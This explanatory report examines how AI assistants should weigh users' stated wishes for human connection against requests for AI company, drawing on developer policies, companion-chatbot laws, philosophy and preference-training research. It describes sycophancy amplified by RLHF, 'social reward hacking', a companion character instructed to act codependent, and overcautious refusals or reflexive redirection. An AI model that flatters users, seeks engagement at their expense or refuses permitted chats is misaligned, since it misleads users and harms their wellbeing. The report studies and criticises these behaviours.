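In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. It consulted the American Psychological Association, which advised that AI tools might benefit young people if balanced with human interaction. Under the principles, the assistant should encourage support from parents, other trusted adults or professionals when there is a credible risk of harm, and should make clear that AI cannot replace real-world care.

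OpenAI tightened its rules on 18 August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the assistant should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. These limits are much easier to apply than the general rule on relationships, because a reviewer can spot "I missed you" in a single reply, while finding out whether a relationship with the assistant has weakened someone's desire for friends could take months.

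Some protections are features of the product and don't depend on what the model writes. Teenagers receive reminders to take a break, and parents who have linked their accounts can set quiet hours. OpenAI applies the teenage version when users say they are teenagers or its system estimates that they are under 18. A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult would miss these protections unless they gave their real age.

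### Claude's constitution

Anthropic takes a different approach with its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and explains the reasons for them. Anthropic published the document on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. The web version opens with nearly the same preface, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a major revision.

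Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider users' long-term well-being as well as their requests, without being paternalistic. Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. They want it to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled.

The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and in that case relying on Claude is fine. If they have said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account, and finished code may not be the best help.

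A user who has never mentioned wanting more friends may be content to chat with Claude every evening. The September remark is like the programmer's wish to improve, because it gives Claude a specific reason to doubt that the person who made it would approve of twenty such evenings in a month.

#### The example of emotional support

The constitution applies the test to someone who relies on Claude for emotional support. Claude can give that support while making clear that it wants the person to have other good sources of support.

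Suppose a woman writes to Claude every night for two weeks after her mother dies. Claude should respond to her grief, because that is the help she asked for. At some point, it might ask who else knew her mother well. If she mentions that her sister is visiting on Saturday, Claude could ask whether they have anything planned. On another night, it might just listen to a story about her mother's garden.

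The example does not make Claude's support conditional on her calling the sister. Askell and colleagues also warn against training a model to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. They fear the model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about meeting the person's needs, and act that way in other situations.

The test is hard to apply because reflective endorsement is hypothetical. Claude may meet the woman at eleven at night, when she is tired and upset, and has to estimate what she would think after sleeping well and looking honestly at the past two weeks. The estimate will be better if she has told Claude what she wants from her life; otherwise, Claude may substitute its own idea of a good life for hers.

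### A fixed limit and a judgement

If someone who has quarrelled with their friends writes that Claude or ChatGPT is the only one they need, OpenAI's examples rule out a reply that welcomes this. Claude shouldn't welcome it either, because Askell and colleagues count fostering isolation among the things people widely recognise as corrosive. Both assistants could take the complaint seriously and ask whether any of the friendships is worth repairing.

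They might disagree about a divorced man who has thought carefully for a year and decided he has had enough of dating. He talks to an AI partner every night. He says it has made him even less interested in meeting anyone, and he is happy about that.

Taken literally, OpenAI's rule forbids this relationship because the relationship reduces his desire for human ones, and his consent makes no difference because the rule is root-level. A defender could reply that the user had lost interest in human relationships before he met the chatbot, so it has undermined very little. Under Claude's constitution, his considered approval would count heavily in favour of continuing. Claude might still ask now and then whether he was lonely, since the constitution also warns against isolation.

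The test in Claude's constitution is stricter in other cases. Suppose a user says they enjoy ringing their aunt for recipes and want to keep doing it, then asks the assistant for a soup recipe. "Respect real-world ties" hardly applies, because the user isn't forming a relationship with the assistant. But the constitution's test covers reliance of any kind, and the user has given a reason to think they would rather ask their aunt. Claude could give the recipe and mention the aunt.

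Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, and that they make violations easier to identify. These advantages matter when a company earns money from its customers' attachment. The company could instruct a model to assume that every customer has thought carefully about the relationship and approves of it. A model that relies on judgement would have to notice that this is implausible, whereas a model with a fixed limit could ignore the instruction. But a fixed limit doesn't allow an exception for the divorced man.

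OpenAI argues that even very capable models will need explicit public rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to weigh competing values, and people can debate a rule only if they can read it. This is a good reason to publish the standard, but it doesn't show that the standard must be the same for every user, since a company can also publish the questions it wants a model to consider.

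| Question | OpenAI's rule (2025 text) | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| What does it limit? | Relationships that undermine human ones | Reliance the person would not endorse |
| Can the user's considered approval change the answer? | No | Yes, though other values still count |
| Does it cover practical help? | Hardly | Yes |
| What is hardest to establish? | The relationship's effect on the user | What the user would think on reflection |

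### Products sold as companions

Companies that sell companionship have a more direct reason to encourage attachment, and some have designed characters to do so. Instructions for Ani, a character in xAI's Grok app, became public in 2025. They told the model to play a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. OpenAI's examples would rule out much of this behaviour, but its rules don't apply to xAI.

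Companies have mostly become more restrictive where children are involved. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards document had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed those passages. Two months later, Character.ai announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

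Unlike people who start with a homework question and gradually come to depend on the assistant, adults who choose a companion product have asked for a character who seems affectionate, and many know exactly what they are getting. But choosing a romantic character doesn't mean choosing to see less of one's friends. A companion also goes beyond playing a part if it insists that its love is authentic when the person sincerely wants to know. Some companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* insisted that their love was authentic.

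### What the laws require

Laws on companion chatbots impose four main kinds of duty on companies: to tell people that they are talking to a machine, to interrupt long sessions with break reminders, to restrict what a chatbot may show or write to minors, and not to design products that foster dependence.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day. If the interaction continues, operators must repeat the notice at least every three hours. They must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring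 users to crisis services. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot partly by what the system can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several interactions, so the definition could cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Customer-service bots and many video game characters are exempt.

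California's SB 243 requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. When operators know a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot is artificial and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Like New York, California requires a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

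An earlier version of the California bill would also have restricted rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, which can keep people coming back as slot machines do. Lawmakers removed this provision before passing the bill, so the final law regulates what operators tell users much more than how they try to retain them.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft would forbid providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and make it easy to leave an emotional companionship service. Children would need a guardian's consent to use such a service. The final rules may differ.

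| Duty | New York | California | China's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | At the start and every three hours | When users might be misled; always for known minors | At first use and when users show signs of dependence |
| Break reminder | None | Every three hours for known minors | After two hours of continuous use |
| Specific limits for minors | None | Sexually explicit material | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
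| Ban on fostering dependence | None | None | Forbidden as a design goal |

The European Union has a more general ban that could apply to extreme cases. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits harmful systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Act might cover an AI companion that pressured a lonely person into giving up their job, but almost certainly not one that was just pleasant enough to fill most of their evenings.

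#### What the duties would change for one user

Suppose the November user chats with a companion for two and a half hours on twenty evenings in a month. California law would not require any break reminders if the user is an adult. New York law would require a notice each evening that the companion is not human, which the user already knows. China's draft rules would require a reminder to pause after two hours each evening, for a total of twenty that month.

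Even those twenty reminders would ignore what the user wants. A contented user would get the same message as someone who had hoped to see their friends, or someone who can't leave home and might have nothing to do during a break. Time limits are easy for regulators to enforce because they don't depend on what each user wants, but this also means they can't help users act on their wishes.

The ban on designing products to replace social interaction comes closer to addressing displacement. However, a company rarely needs to intend this effect to produce it. If it trains a companion to be as enjoyable as possible, some customers may see less of their friends. A regulator would then have to rely on evidence about outcomes, and research on displacement among users of companion products is still weak.

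### Nature, virtual worlds and a user's own wishes

None of the companion laws described here would help someone who wanted to walk in the woods but spent the evening in a generated forest. The California and New York laws apply to systems that offer relationships, so they would not cover a virtual landscape without a character in it. China's draft likewise applies to services that imitate human personality and communication.

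The developers' documents come slightly closer to addressing preferences for real experience. OpenAI's phrase "connection to the wider world" could include the outdoors, but all four of its examples are about feelings and relationships. The test in Anthropic's constitution applies more clearly. If someone has told Claude that they want to spend more time outside, Claude could reasonably ask whether another virtual walk is what they had in mind. But the constitution applies only to Claude, and the virtual walk might come from Google's Genie 4.

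The companion laws also don't require a company to record a user's wish for real experience or act on it later. OpenAI's new guidance on memory may lead its models to take such wishes into account, but a model's interpretation of an old remark is less dependable than a setting the user controls. OpenAI already lets teenagers or their parents choose study hours, during which ChatGPT by default guides the teenager through homework problems step by step. A similar optional setting could let adults reserve certain evenings for friends or walks, and ask the assistant to remind them if they start chatting anyway.

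## What should an assistant do when a request conflicts with a stated preference?

An optional setting for reserving evenings would help only the people who switched it on. For everyone else, including the November user, an assistant may have only an old remark and a new request to go on. A developer could train the assistant to follow the latest request, hold the user to the earlier wish, do whatever seems best for the user's well-being, or help the user decide. Research can inform this choice but can't settle it, so any recommendation is partly a value judgement.

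### Four answers

The case for following the latest request is that the user knows much more about their own evening than the assistant does. People also change their minds, and they don't have to tell the assistant when they do. If the assistant gets it wrong, the user usually loses one evening. But this rule treats every request as a change of mind. People who want to break a habit keep asking for it, so an assistant that always follows the latest request can never help them break it.

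An assistant might favor the earlier wish because the user was thinking about their life in September and about getting to bedtime in November. One evening of chat does almost no harm, so choosing it can be reasonable each night. But the user may never have chosen to spend twenty evenings a month this way, and the September remark is the only view they have expressed about the overall pattern. Still, an earlier wish isn't always wiser, and the user may have said it because it sounded like the right thing to say.

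Since a request and a stated preference can both be mistaken, an assistant might aim for the user's well-being instead. In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues argue that an appropriate relationship between a user and an assistant should respect four values: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They use "benefit" mostly for short-term effects, such as cheering someone up, and "flourishing" for a person's long-term growth into who they want to be. An assistant that considered only the immediate request would neglect the user's flourishing.

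An assistant rarely knows what is best for a particular person. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness slightly on average, but that average doesn't show whether a given user would be better off going out tonight. Manzini and colleagues say it would be hard to defend requiring every user to treat an assistant as a tool for self-improvement. They warn against assistants that paternalistically make decisions at odds with the user's own idea of their interests.

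They suggest borrowing medicine's model of shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes their goals and circumstances, and the two decide together. In November, the assistant could contribute its record of the September remark, and the user could contribute what the assistant doesn't know.

Helping the user decide seems the best default. This is a judgement, based mainly on the fact that a question takes little time and the user can answer it. But a question can steer people, and someone who is exhausted may not want to discuss their goals. It is therefore often best for the assistant to mention the conflict in a single sentence and then do what the user asked.

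### What people say and what they click

Social media companies face a similar problem when they decide what to show people. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied it among Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they didn't engage with the high-quality sources more.

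The researchers interviewed 20 of these people and asked them to build a feed for an imaginary person, such as a young activist, from 15 posts. Participants mostly put trustworthy sources near the top. On average, randomly generated feeds were more similar to a feed ranked by engagement than the participants' feeds were.

This shows that what people say they want can differ from what they click, but not how often. Kim and colleagues left out four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview people who did. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet, since someone only had to engage with low-quality news and give that category one coin or none. Splitting ten coins equally among eight posts would give each post 1.25 coins, so someone who gave a category one coin had hardly rejected it.

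Neither measure shows for certain what the participants value. A hurried click records what caught someone's attention, perhaps because it annoyed them. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many similar ones. The coins record a calmer opinion, but people may give them to whatever they think they ought to read. In the interviews, participants chose for someone else, which reduced the pressure to look good but made the results a less direct guide to what they wanted for themselves. One participant also pointed out that preferences can change from day to day.

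Kim and colleagues accept that people's "true" preferences may be impossible to establish, although they think careful statements come closer than behaviour does. On that view, the September remark should still count for something after twenty evenings of chat. But the user made it in passing and may have given it less thought than participants gave to their coins.

### Wanting to want something

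The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to describe what clicks and statements both miss. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he distinguished between wanting to do something and wanting to have a certain desire. Notes on the essay from Pomona College set out his main terms:

- A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as chat with an AI.
- A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a first-order desire.
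- A *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular first-order desire should be the one that moves you to act.

Frankfurt gave the example of a doctor who wants to feel a craving for drugs, so as to understand addicted patients, but doesn't want to take any. He used it to show that a person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

He also described three people with the same addiction. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes he acted on a different desire. A willing addict is delighted to want it. A wanton addict has never cared which desire he acts on. Three people who each spend twenty evenings a month with a chatbot could differ in the same way, though most such users wouldn't be addicted. One might wish they wanted it less, another might be glad to want it, and the third might never have thought about it. Their chat logs might look the same.

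This distinction matters for paternalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin thought a decision deserves protection from interference when it is rooted in the person's own values and commitments. On this view, there is a stronger case for reminding the unwilling user than the contented one.

We can't tell from the September remark which kind of user made it. "I'd like to see my friends more" expresses a first-order desire, and someone can want to see friends and also be happy to want a chat. "Stop me if I start using you instead of people" expresses a wish about which desire the user wants to act on, so it gives an assistant much better grounds for speaking up.

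#### Why a higher-order wish can also mislead

One objection to Frankfurt's theory is that somebody else can tamper with a higher-order wish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hypnotist who changes what a person wants to want. The philosopher John Christman therefore argued that autonomy also depends on how the person came to have the desire. A companion chatbot that told a user every night that human friends always disappoint might have an effect similar to the hypnotist's. An assistant should give less weight to a user's approval of their chatbot habit if the chatbot talked them into it.

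Another objection is that if a first-order desire needs a second-order desire's approval to have authority, the second-order desire may need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt first replied that the series stops when a person makes a decisive commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains that he later appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no "restlessness or resistance" about what moves them. An assistant can sometimes notice whether a user is satisfied in this sense. A user who keeps apologising for being "back again" isn't, but one who cheerfully describes the habit may be.

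Marilyn Friedman questioned whether a person's higher-order desires are any closer to their true self than their other desires. An autistic woman whose family has always told her to be more sociable may wish she wanted to go to parties, while her desire for a quiet evening better reflects who she is. An assistant that always favored the higher-order desire would be favoring what her family wants for her.

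### Binding a later self

A person who expects to give in to temptation may ask others to stop them. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them not to release him even if he begs. An agreement that binds a person's later self is called a Ulysses contract, after Odysseus's Latin name.

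Psychiatry has the most experience with such agreements. A patient who is well can use a self-binding directive to consent in advance to compulsory treatment during a crisis. As *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

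Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) draws on a British survey in which 719 of 932 people with the diagnosis (77%) supported them. Of the 463 supporters whose reasons the researchers analysed, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. Among 65 opponents, 40% said their thinking when unwell was still valid. Fewer than 6% of the people invited filled in a questionnaire, so the level of support among all patients could be quite different.

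The supporters' main reason doesn't apply to most people who chat with an AI, because someone who is tired and lonely can still make decisions. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) discuss patients who usually keep this ability even in a crisis, and argue that overriding such a patient is paternalism even if the patient asked for it earlier. They also point out that compulsory care has uncertain benefits for this group and may weaken patients' ability to look after themselves.

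Lundahl and colleagues don't direct these criticisms at voluntary agreements, which work only while the patient cooperates. Such agreements are the better model for an assistant. It can agree to remind a user of a limit, or even to end a chat at ten o'clock, as long as the user can cancel the arrangement. The user might choose to make cancelling slow, for example by requiring a day's notice, to avoid cancelling because of a passing mood.

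*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains that people who know they face temptation tend to value ways to limit their own choices, such as keeping no junk food at home, while people who face an uncertain future value the freedom to choose later. Whether someone prefers limits or flexibility is a clue to which problem they face. When a user says they want to rely less on AI, an assistant could therefore ask whether they would like a firm limit, a reminder they can ignore, or neither.

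An assistant should also agree only to what it can do. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which examines promises that AI agents cannot keep, counts "Next time we chat, I'll remember your preferences" as a commitment, but does not count a suggestion that the user set a phone reminder. An assistant without memory should suggest the phone reminder. If it instead promises to stop the user next week, they may rely on help it can't give.

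### Preferences that adapt to what is available

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call preferences that change in this way *adaptive preferences*. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, discusses them using Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried that people living in serious deprivation may lower their expectations, so that their satisfaction hides an injustice. A man whose friends have all moved away might likewise come to believe that he never cared much for company.

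If so, his contentment with a chatbot is weaker evidence that he has enough human company. But that doesn't mean an assistant should overrule him. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of them is a good test. Someone whose knees give out may take up chess instead of tennis and come to love it, and few people would tell them that they still really want tennis.

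Observers tend to suspect adaptation in people whose lives they wouldn't want. Elizabeth Barnes's *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) made this point and criticised dismissing disabled people's reports that their lives go well. An assistant that praised "real life" to everyone would make the same mistake. It would also favour people with money and free time. Dinner out costs more than a chat with an AI, a walk in the woods may require a car, and someone who works nights may be free only when their friends are asleep.

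Evidence of adaptation is more useful as a reason to look at someone's options. The man whose friends moved away might like help finding a cheap train ticket to visit one. If he says no, the assistant should believe him. The wish for real friends can be adaptive too, since people learn from those around them what they are supposed to want.

Adaptation is more worrying when the product itself causes it. Kirk and colleagues ask how people can preserve self-determination when their relationships with AI shape their preferences. If a user's friendships faded while an AI companion was encouraging them to stay in, their present contentment is weaker evidence of what they would have chosen otherwise.

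### What the assistant can do

An assistant has several possible moves, and it can combine them.

| Move | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comply without comment | The wish is old, vague or already satisfied | The assistant feeds a habit the user wanted to break |
| Mention the wish once | The wish is recent and the user may have lost sight of it | The user feels watched or judged |
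| Ask what the user wants | The request could mean several things | A tired person has to explain themselves |
| Offer a step toward the real thing | The step is possible and the user still wants it | The offer assumes money, health or friends the user lacks |
| Decline | The user set a specific limit and hasn't cancelled it, or the request would cause serious harm | The user is left with nothing better |

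In most cases, the assistant can mention the stated preference and still comply with the request. For example, it can write, "You said in September that you wanted to see your friends more. Would you like to message someone first, or shall we just talk?" It should then accept the user's answer.

An assistant should mention a user's wish once and then drop it, unless the user asks for more reminders or something important changes. The first mention gives the user information, because they may have forgotten the remark or not noticed how many evenings have gone by. Repeating it every evening would be nagging, because it would add only pressure. Manzini and colleagues make the related recommendation that developers give users a meaningful choice over an assistant's decisions without overtaxing them.

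An assistant shouldn't replace an open reminder of the user's preference with hidden steering, such as deliberately dull replies. The user can't object to steering they don't know about, and they may respond to dull replies by opening another app.

The company behind an assistant may profit from longer chats. If so, it has a reason to train the assistant to treat every request that conflicts with a stated preference as a change of mind, just as a bar that earns money on every drink has a reason to ignore a customer's earlier request to stop at two. Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for cases in which an AI uses social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

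Offering a step toward the real thing can still serve the company behind the assistant, for example if planning one dinner takes three hours of chat. The assistant can check whether its offer would still make sense if the user closed the app right afterwards. Suggesting a two-line text to a friend passes this check, but suggesting that the user first talk through all their feelings about the friend may not.

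### What should change the choice

The more harm a mistake would do, the surer an assistant should be that an earlier wish still stands before acting on it. Suppose a reminder does four points of good for someone who still holds the wish and one point of harm, through irritation, to someone who has dropped it. The reminder breaks even if there is a 20% chance that the wish still stands. Now suppose that refusing to chat also does four points of good for someone who holds the wish, but sixteen points of harm to someone who has dropped it and spends a miserable evening alone. Refusing breaks even only at 80%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a vague remark can justify a reminder without justifying a refusal.

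A recent, specific wish is more likely to still stand than an old or vague one. If a user says "I want to keep Fridays free for my friends this month," the assistant knows when the wish applies and when it ends. "I should get out more" includes no such details, and people often say it without meaning to do anything about it.

Memory systems can make an outdated wish look current. If a program shortens a rueful joke to "user wants more friends", it loses the tone and date, and the assistant may still be acting on the note a year later. Developers can reduce this problem by storing the user's own words with the date and letting the user correct or delete them. When an assistant brings up an old wish, it should mention when the user expressed it, so the user can easily say that things have changed.

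An assistant should be more persistent when it sees signs of harm. If a user has stopped eating properly, is missing work or hasn't slept, one polite mention isn't enough, whatever they said earlier. If someone is in immediate danger, the assistant should focus on getting them help and set aside their social goals. Harm to other people also matters. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a relationship with an AI that benefits the user but leads them to neglect loved ones who depend on them.

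Age also matters. A fourteen-year-old has had less time to find out what kind of friendships they want, and the habits they form may last, so an assistant has more reason to encourage human contact even if they haven't asked for it. Age should count for much less among adults, because an assistant has no good reason to assume that a woman of eighty is confused about what she likes.

The assistant should consider what else the user could do. A friend may be free at seven in the evening, but at three in the morning, suggesting a call mostly reminds the user that they are alone. Alternatives can also disappear because people rely on AI. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who doesn't sign up for a support programme because their AI assistant already helps them get around the city. If the company later drops that feature, the person may have no help. An assistant could reasonably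 mention this risk once, since the user may not have thought of it.

### Four cases

The replies recommended here are judgements, and small changes in the facts could change them.

#### Friends and role-play

Two weeks ago, a user told an assistant that they wanted to spend Friday evenings with friends. It is now seven o'clock on a Friday, and they ask for a long fantasy role-play.

In a good reply, the assistant says it is happy to play, mentions the plan for Fridays and asks whether the user would like to message anyone first. If the user just wants the story, the assistant should tell it well and not use the wizard to lecture the user about friendship.

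The assistant would respond badly if it refused to play until the user had contacted a friend, or if it ignored the plan and ended the evening on a cliffhanger designed to bring the user back the next day.

The user's wish is recent and specific, and their friends may still be free, so mentioning it is worth the small interruption. But the user didn't ask the assistant to enforce the plan. They may have seen their friends on Thursday, or they may enjoy role-play as a hobby, as other people enjoy novels. If they say they miss playing with others, the assistant could offer to turn the story into a game for four people, so that the role-play supplements their time with friends.

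#### A request to be stopped

A month ago, a user wrote, "If I start coming to you instead of people, stop me." Tonight, after a furious argument with their brother, they want to vent.

The assistant should respond to the argument first. After the user has had a chance to describe it, the assistant can quote their request, ask whether there is anyone they would like to tell, and offer to help write a message. If the user says, "Not tonight," the assistant should keep listening.

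The assistant should not announce that the user had asked to be stopped and then end the conversation, because that might leave someone who is upset with nobody to talk to. It also should not tell the user that they don't need anyone else because it is always available.

This request is a second-order volition, so it deserves more weight than a general wish for friends. The assistant can bring up the request on later evenings without nagging, because the user asked it to. But one angry evening doesn't show that the user is replacing people with AI, and they didn't say what "stop me" should involve. The assistant could ask them once they are calmer. They might choose a twenty-minute limit on venting, and the assistant could then end such chats at that point unless the user cancelled the limit or was in danger.

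#### A virtual forest

A man who can no longer leave his home asks for a virtual forest, although he has often said that he loves forests and that screens are a poor replacement for them.

When a user who prefers real forests asks for a simulated one, a good reply helps him get it and asks what he would like it to be. He might want a beech wood in October or the path he used to walk with his dog. The assistant doesn't need to mention that he prefers real forests, since he already knows that.

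The assistant would be responding badly if it told the user that nothing compares with the real thing and suggested a short walk, or if it praised his courage when he had only asked for some trees.

His request doesn't conflict with his preference, because his first choice is out of reach. He may still care whether the forest exists, so the assistant could offer a choice between a generated forest and live video from a real one. It also shouldn't assume he can never go out again. If he mentions that a friend has offered to push his wheelchair, the assistant could help find a path with a firm surface.

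He may come to rely on this forest, which gives its developer some responsibility. Manzini and colleagues argue that when people depend on a product for important needs, developers should try to limit the harm if they withdraw it. The forest's developer could warn him well in advance and let him save a recording.

#### No more reminders

A 58-year-old woman talks to a companion chatbot every night. She has thought about this habit, she is happy, and she asks the chatbot to stop suggesting that she meet people.

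The companion should agree and tell her how to turn the suggestions back on. It should then stop making them and continue to be good company. If it can't store her request, it should say so and explain where she can set this preference herself.

The companion would be wrong to agree to her request and then casually ask every week whether she had seen anyone nice lately. Treating her happiness as a symptom would be worse. The companion also shouldn't take her request as permission to compete with the people in her life. For example, if she mentions that her niece has invited her to lunch, it shouldn't say that it will miss her.

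Her request is recent and specific, concerns her own life, and reflects her considered approval of the habit. Those features should carry the most weight. She may have adapted to having few friends, but that possibility doesn't entitle a program to keep testing her. Manzini and colleagues set only minimum requirements for relationships with assistants, so that people can work out for themselves what kind of relationship they want, if any.

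The company has an interest in believing her, since it benefits if she is happy using the companion every night. It should therefore make sure that the companion never encouraged her request and that she can turn suggestions back on as easily as she turned them off. Her request covers only unprompted suggestions. If she later says she feels cut off and asks what to do, the companion should answer honestly, even if the best answer is to spend fewer evenings with it.

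## How can training push assistants toward substitutes?

Even a developer that wants its assistant to give the replies recommended above can end up training it to offer substitutes, because preference training rewards replies that people like when they read them.

### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then usually train it on examples of good replies. Preference training comes next and typically has four steps.

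1. The model writes two or more replies to the same message.
2. A rater picks the better reply.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a separate *reward model*, which gives any reply a score, called its reward.
4. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

In the third step, developers commonly assume that rewards and choices are related by the Bradley–Terry model. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

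P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning, and that chance approaches 100% as A's lead in reward grows.

Suppose reply A to the November user offers to talk until bedtime, and reply B suggests calling a friend first. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the reward gap must be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

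The fourth step can turn this modest preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the most common form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train the model to earn high rewards but penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Here r is the reply's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

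If the model originally wrote A and B equally often, a gap of 0.41 has these effects:

| Training strength (β) | How often the model offers to stay and talk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

At a strength of 1, the model offers company as often as raters preferred it. At 10, it almost never suggests calling a friend, although four in ten raters preferred that reply. The calculation includes only the raters' choices, so the results would be the same whether users later felt better or stopped seeing their friends.

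If raters preferred replies that suggest turning to a friend, the same process would amplify that preference. It has little effect on replies that the original model almost never writes, unless their rewards are extremely high. Real training only approximates this ideal case, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how any particular product will behave.

### What raters reward

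In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how preference training affects a model's manner. They trained a small Llama model on ratings collected from 1,500 people in 2023, then invited some of those people back two years later. The 530 who returned talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The four included the original model and two versions trained on the ratings.

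Participants preferred both trained versions to the original. On a scale from 1 to 10, another AI model scored those versions 0.63 points higher than the original for relationship-seeking and 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery.

Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more relationship-seeking or sycophancy, even after the researchers controlled for reply length. One extra point of relationship-seeking went with a rating 1.1 points higher out of 100, and one extra point of sycophancy with a rating about 2.3 points higher. But the link was much stronger for specific, concrete replies, where one extra point went with a rating 4.9 points higher, and training made replies more specific too. Developers can't simply drop preference training to avoid its social side effects, because it also makes assistants more useful.

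A warm assistant can encourage someone to go out, so a relationship-seeking reply doesn't necessarily substitute for a friend. Sycophancy may lead to substitution more directly. If a user says after a quarrel that their friends don't care about them, a sycophantic assistant may agree.

For each of a set of factual questions, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that agreed with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as their theory predicts.

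### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

Raters usually judge a reply or a short conversation, but people may use an assistant for years. Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial to test whether the appeal of relationship-seeking behaviour lasts.

The researchers controlled this behaviour with a *steering vector*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a list that made the model's replies more relationship-seeking when they added it to these numbers and less so when they subtracted it. They created five versions of the same Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely social, by adding or subtracting all or half of the vector, or leaving the model unchanged. They didn't use written instructions to set the model's manner because participants could have talked the model out of following them. A preliminary study with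 297 people confirmed that the vector changed the model's manner smoothly and hardly affected its coherence.

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 completed at least one session. It randomly assigned which version of the AI each person used, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions roughly a month later.

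The main results compare the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | Difference for relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| How helpful the AI was, whole month (0–100) | +0.2; could be chance |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
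| Intention to seek AI company in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations; could be chance |

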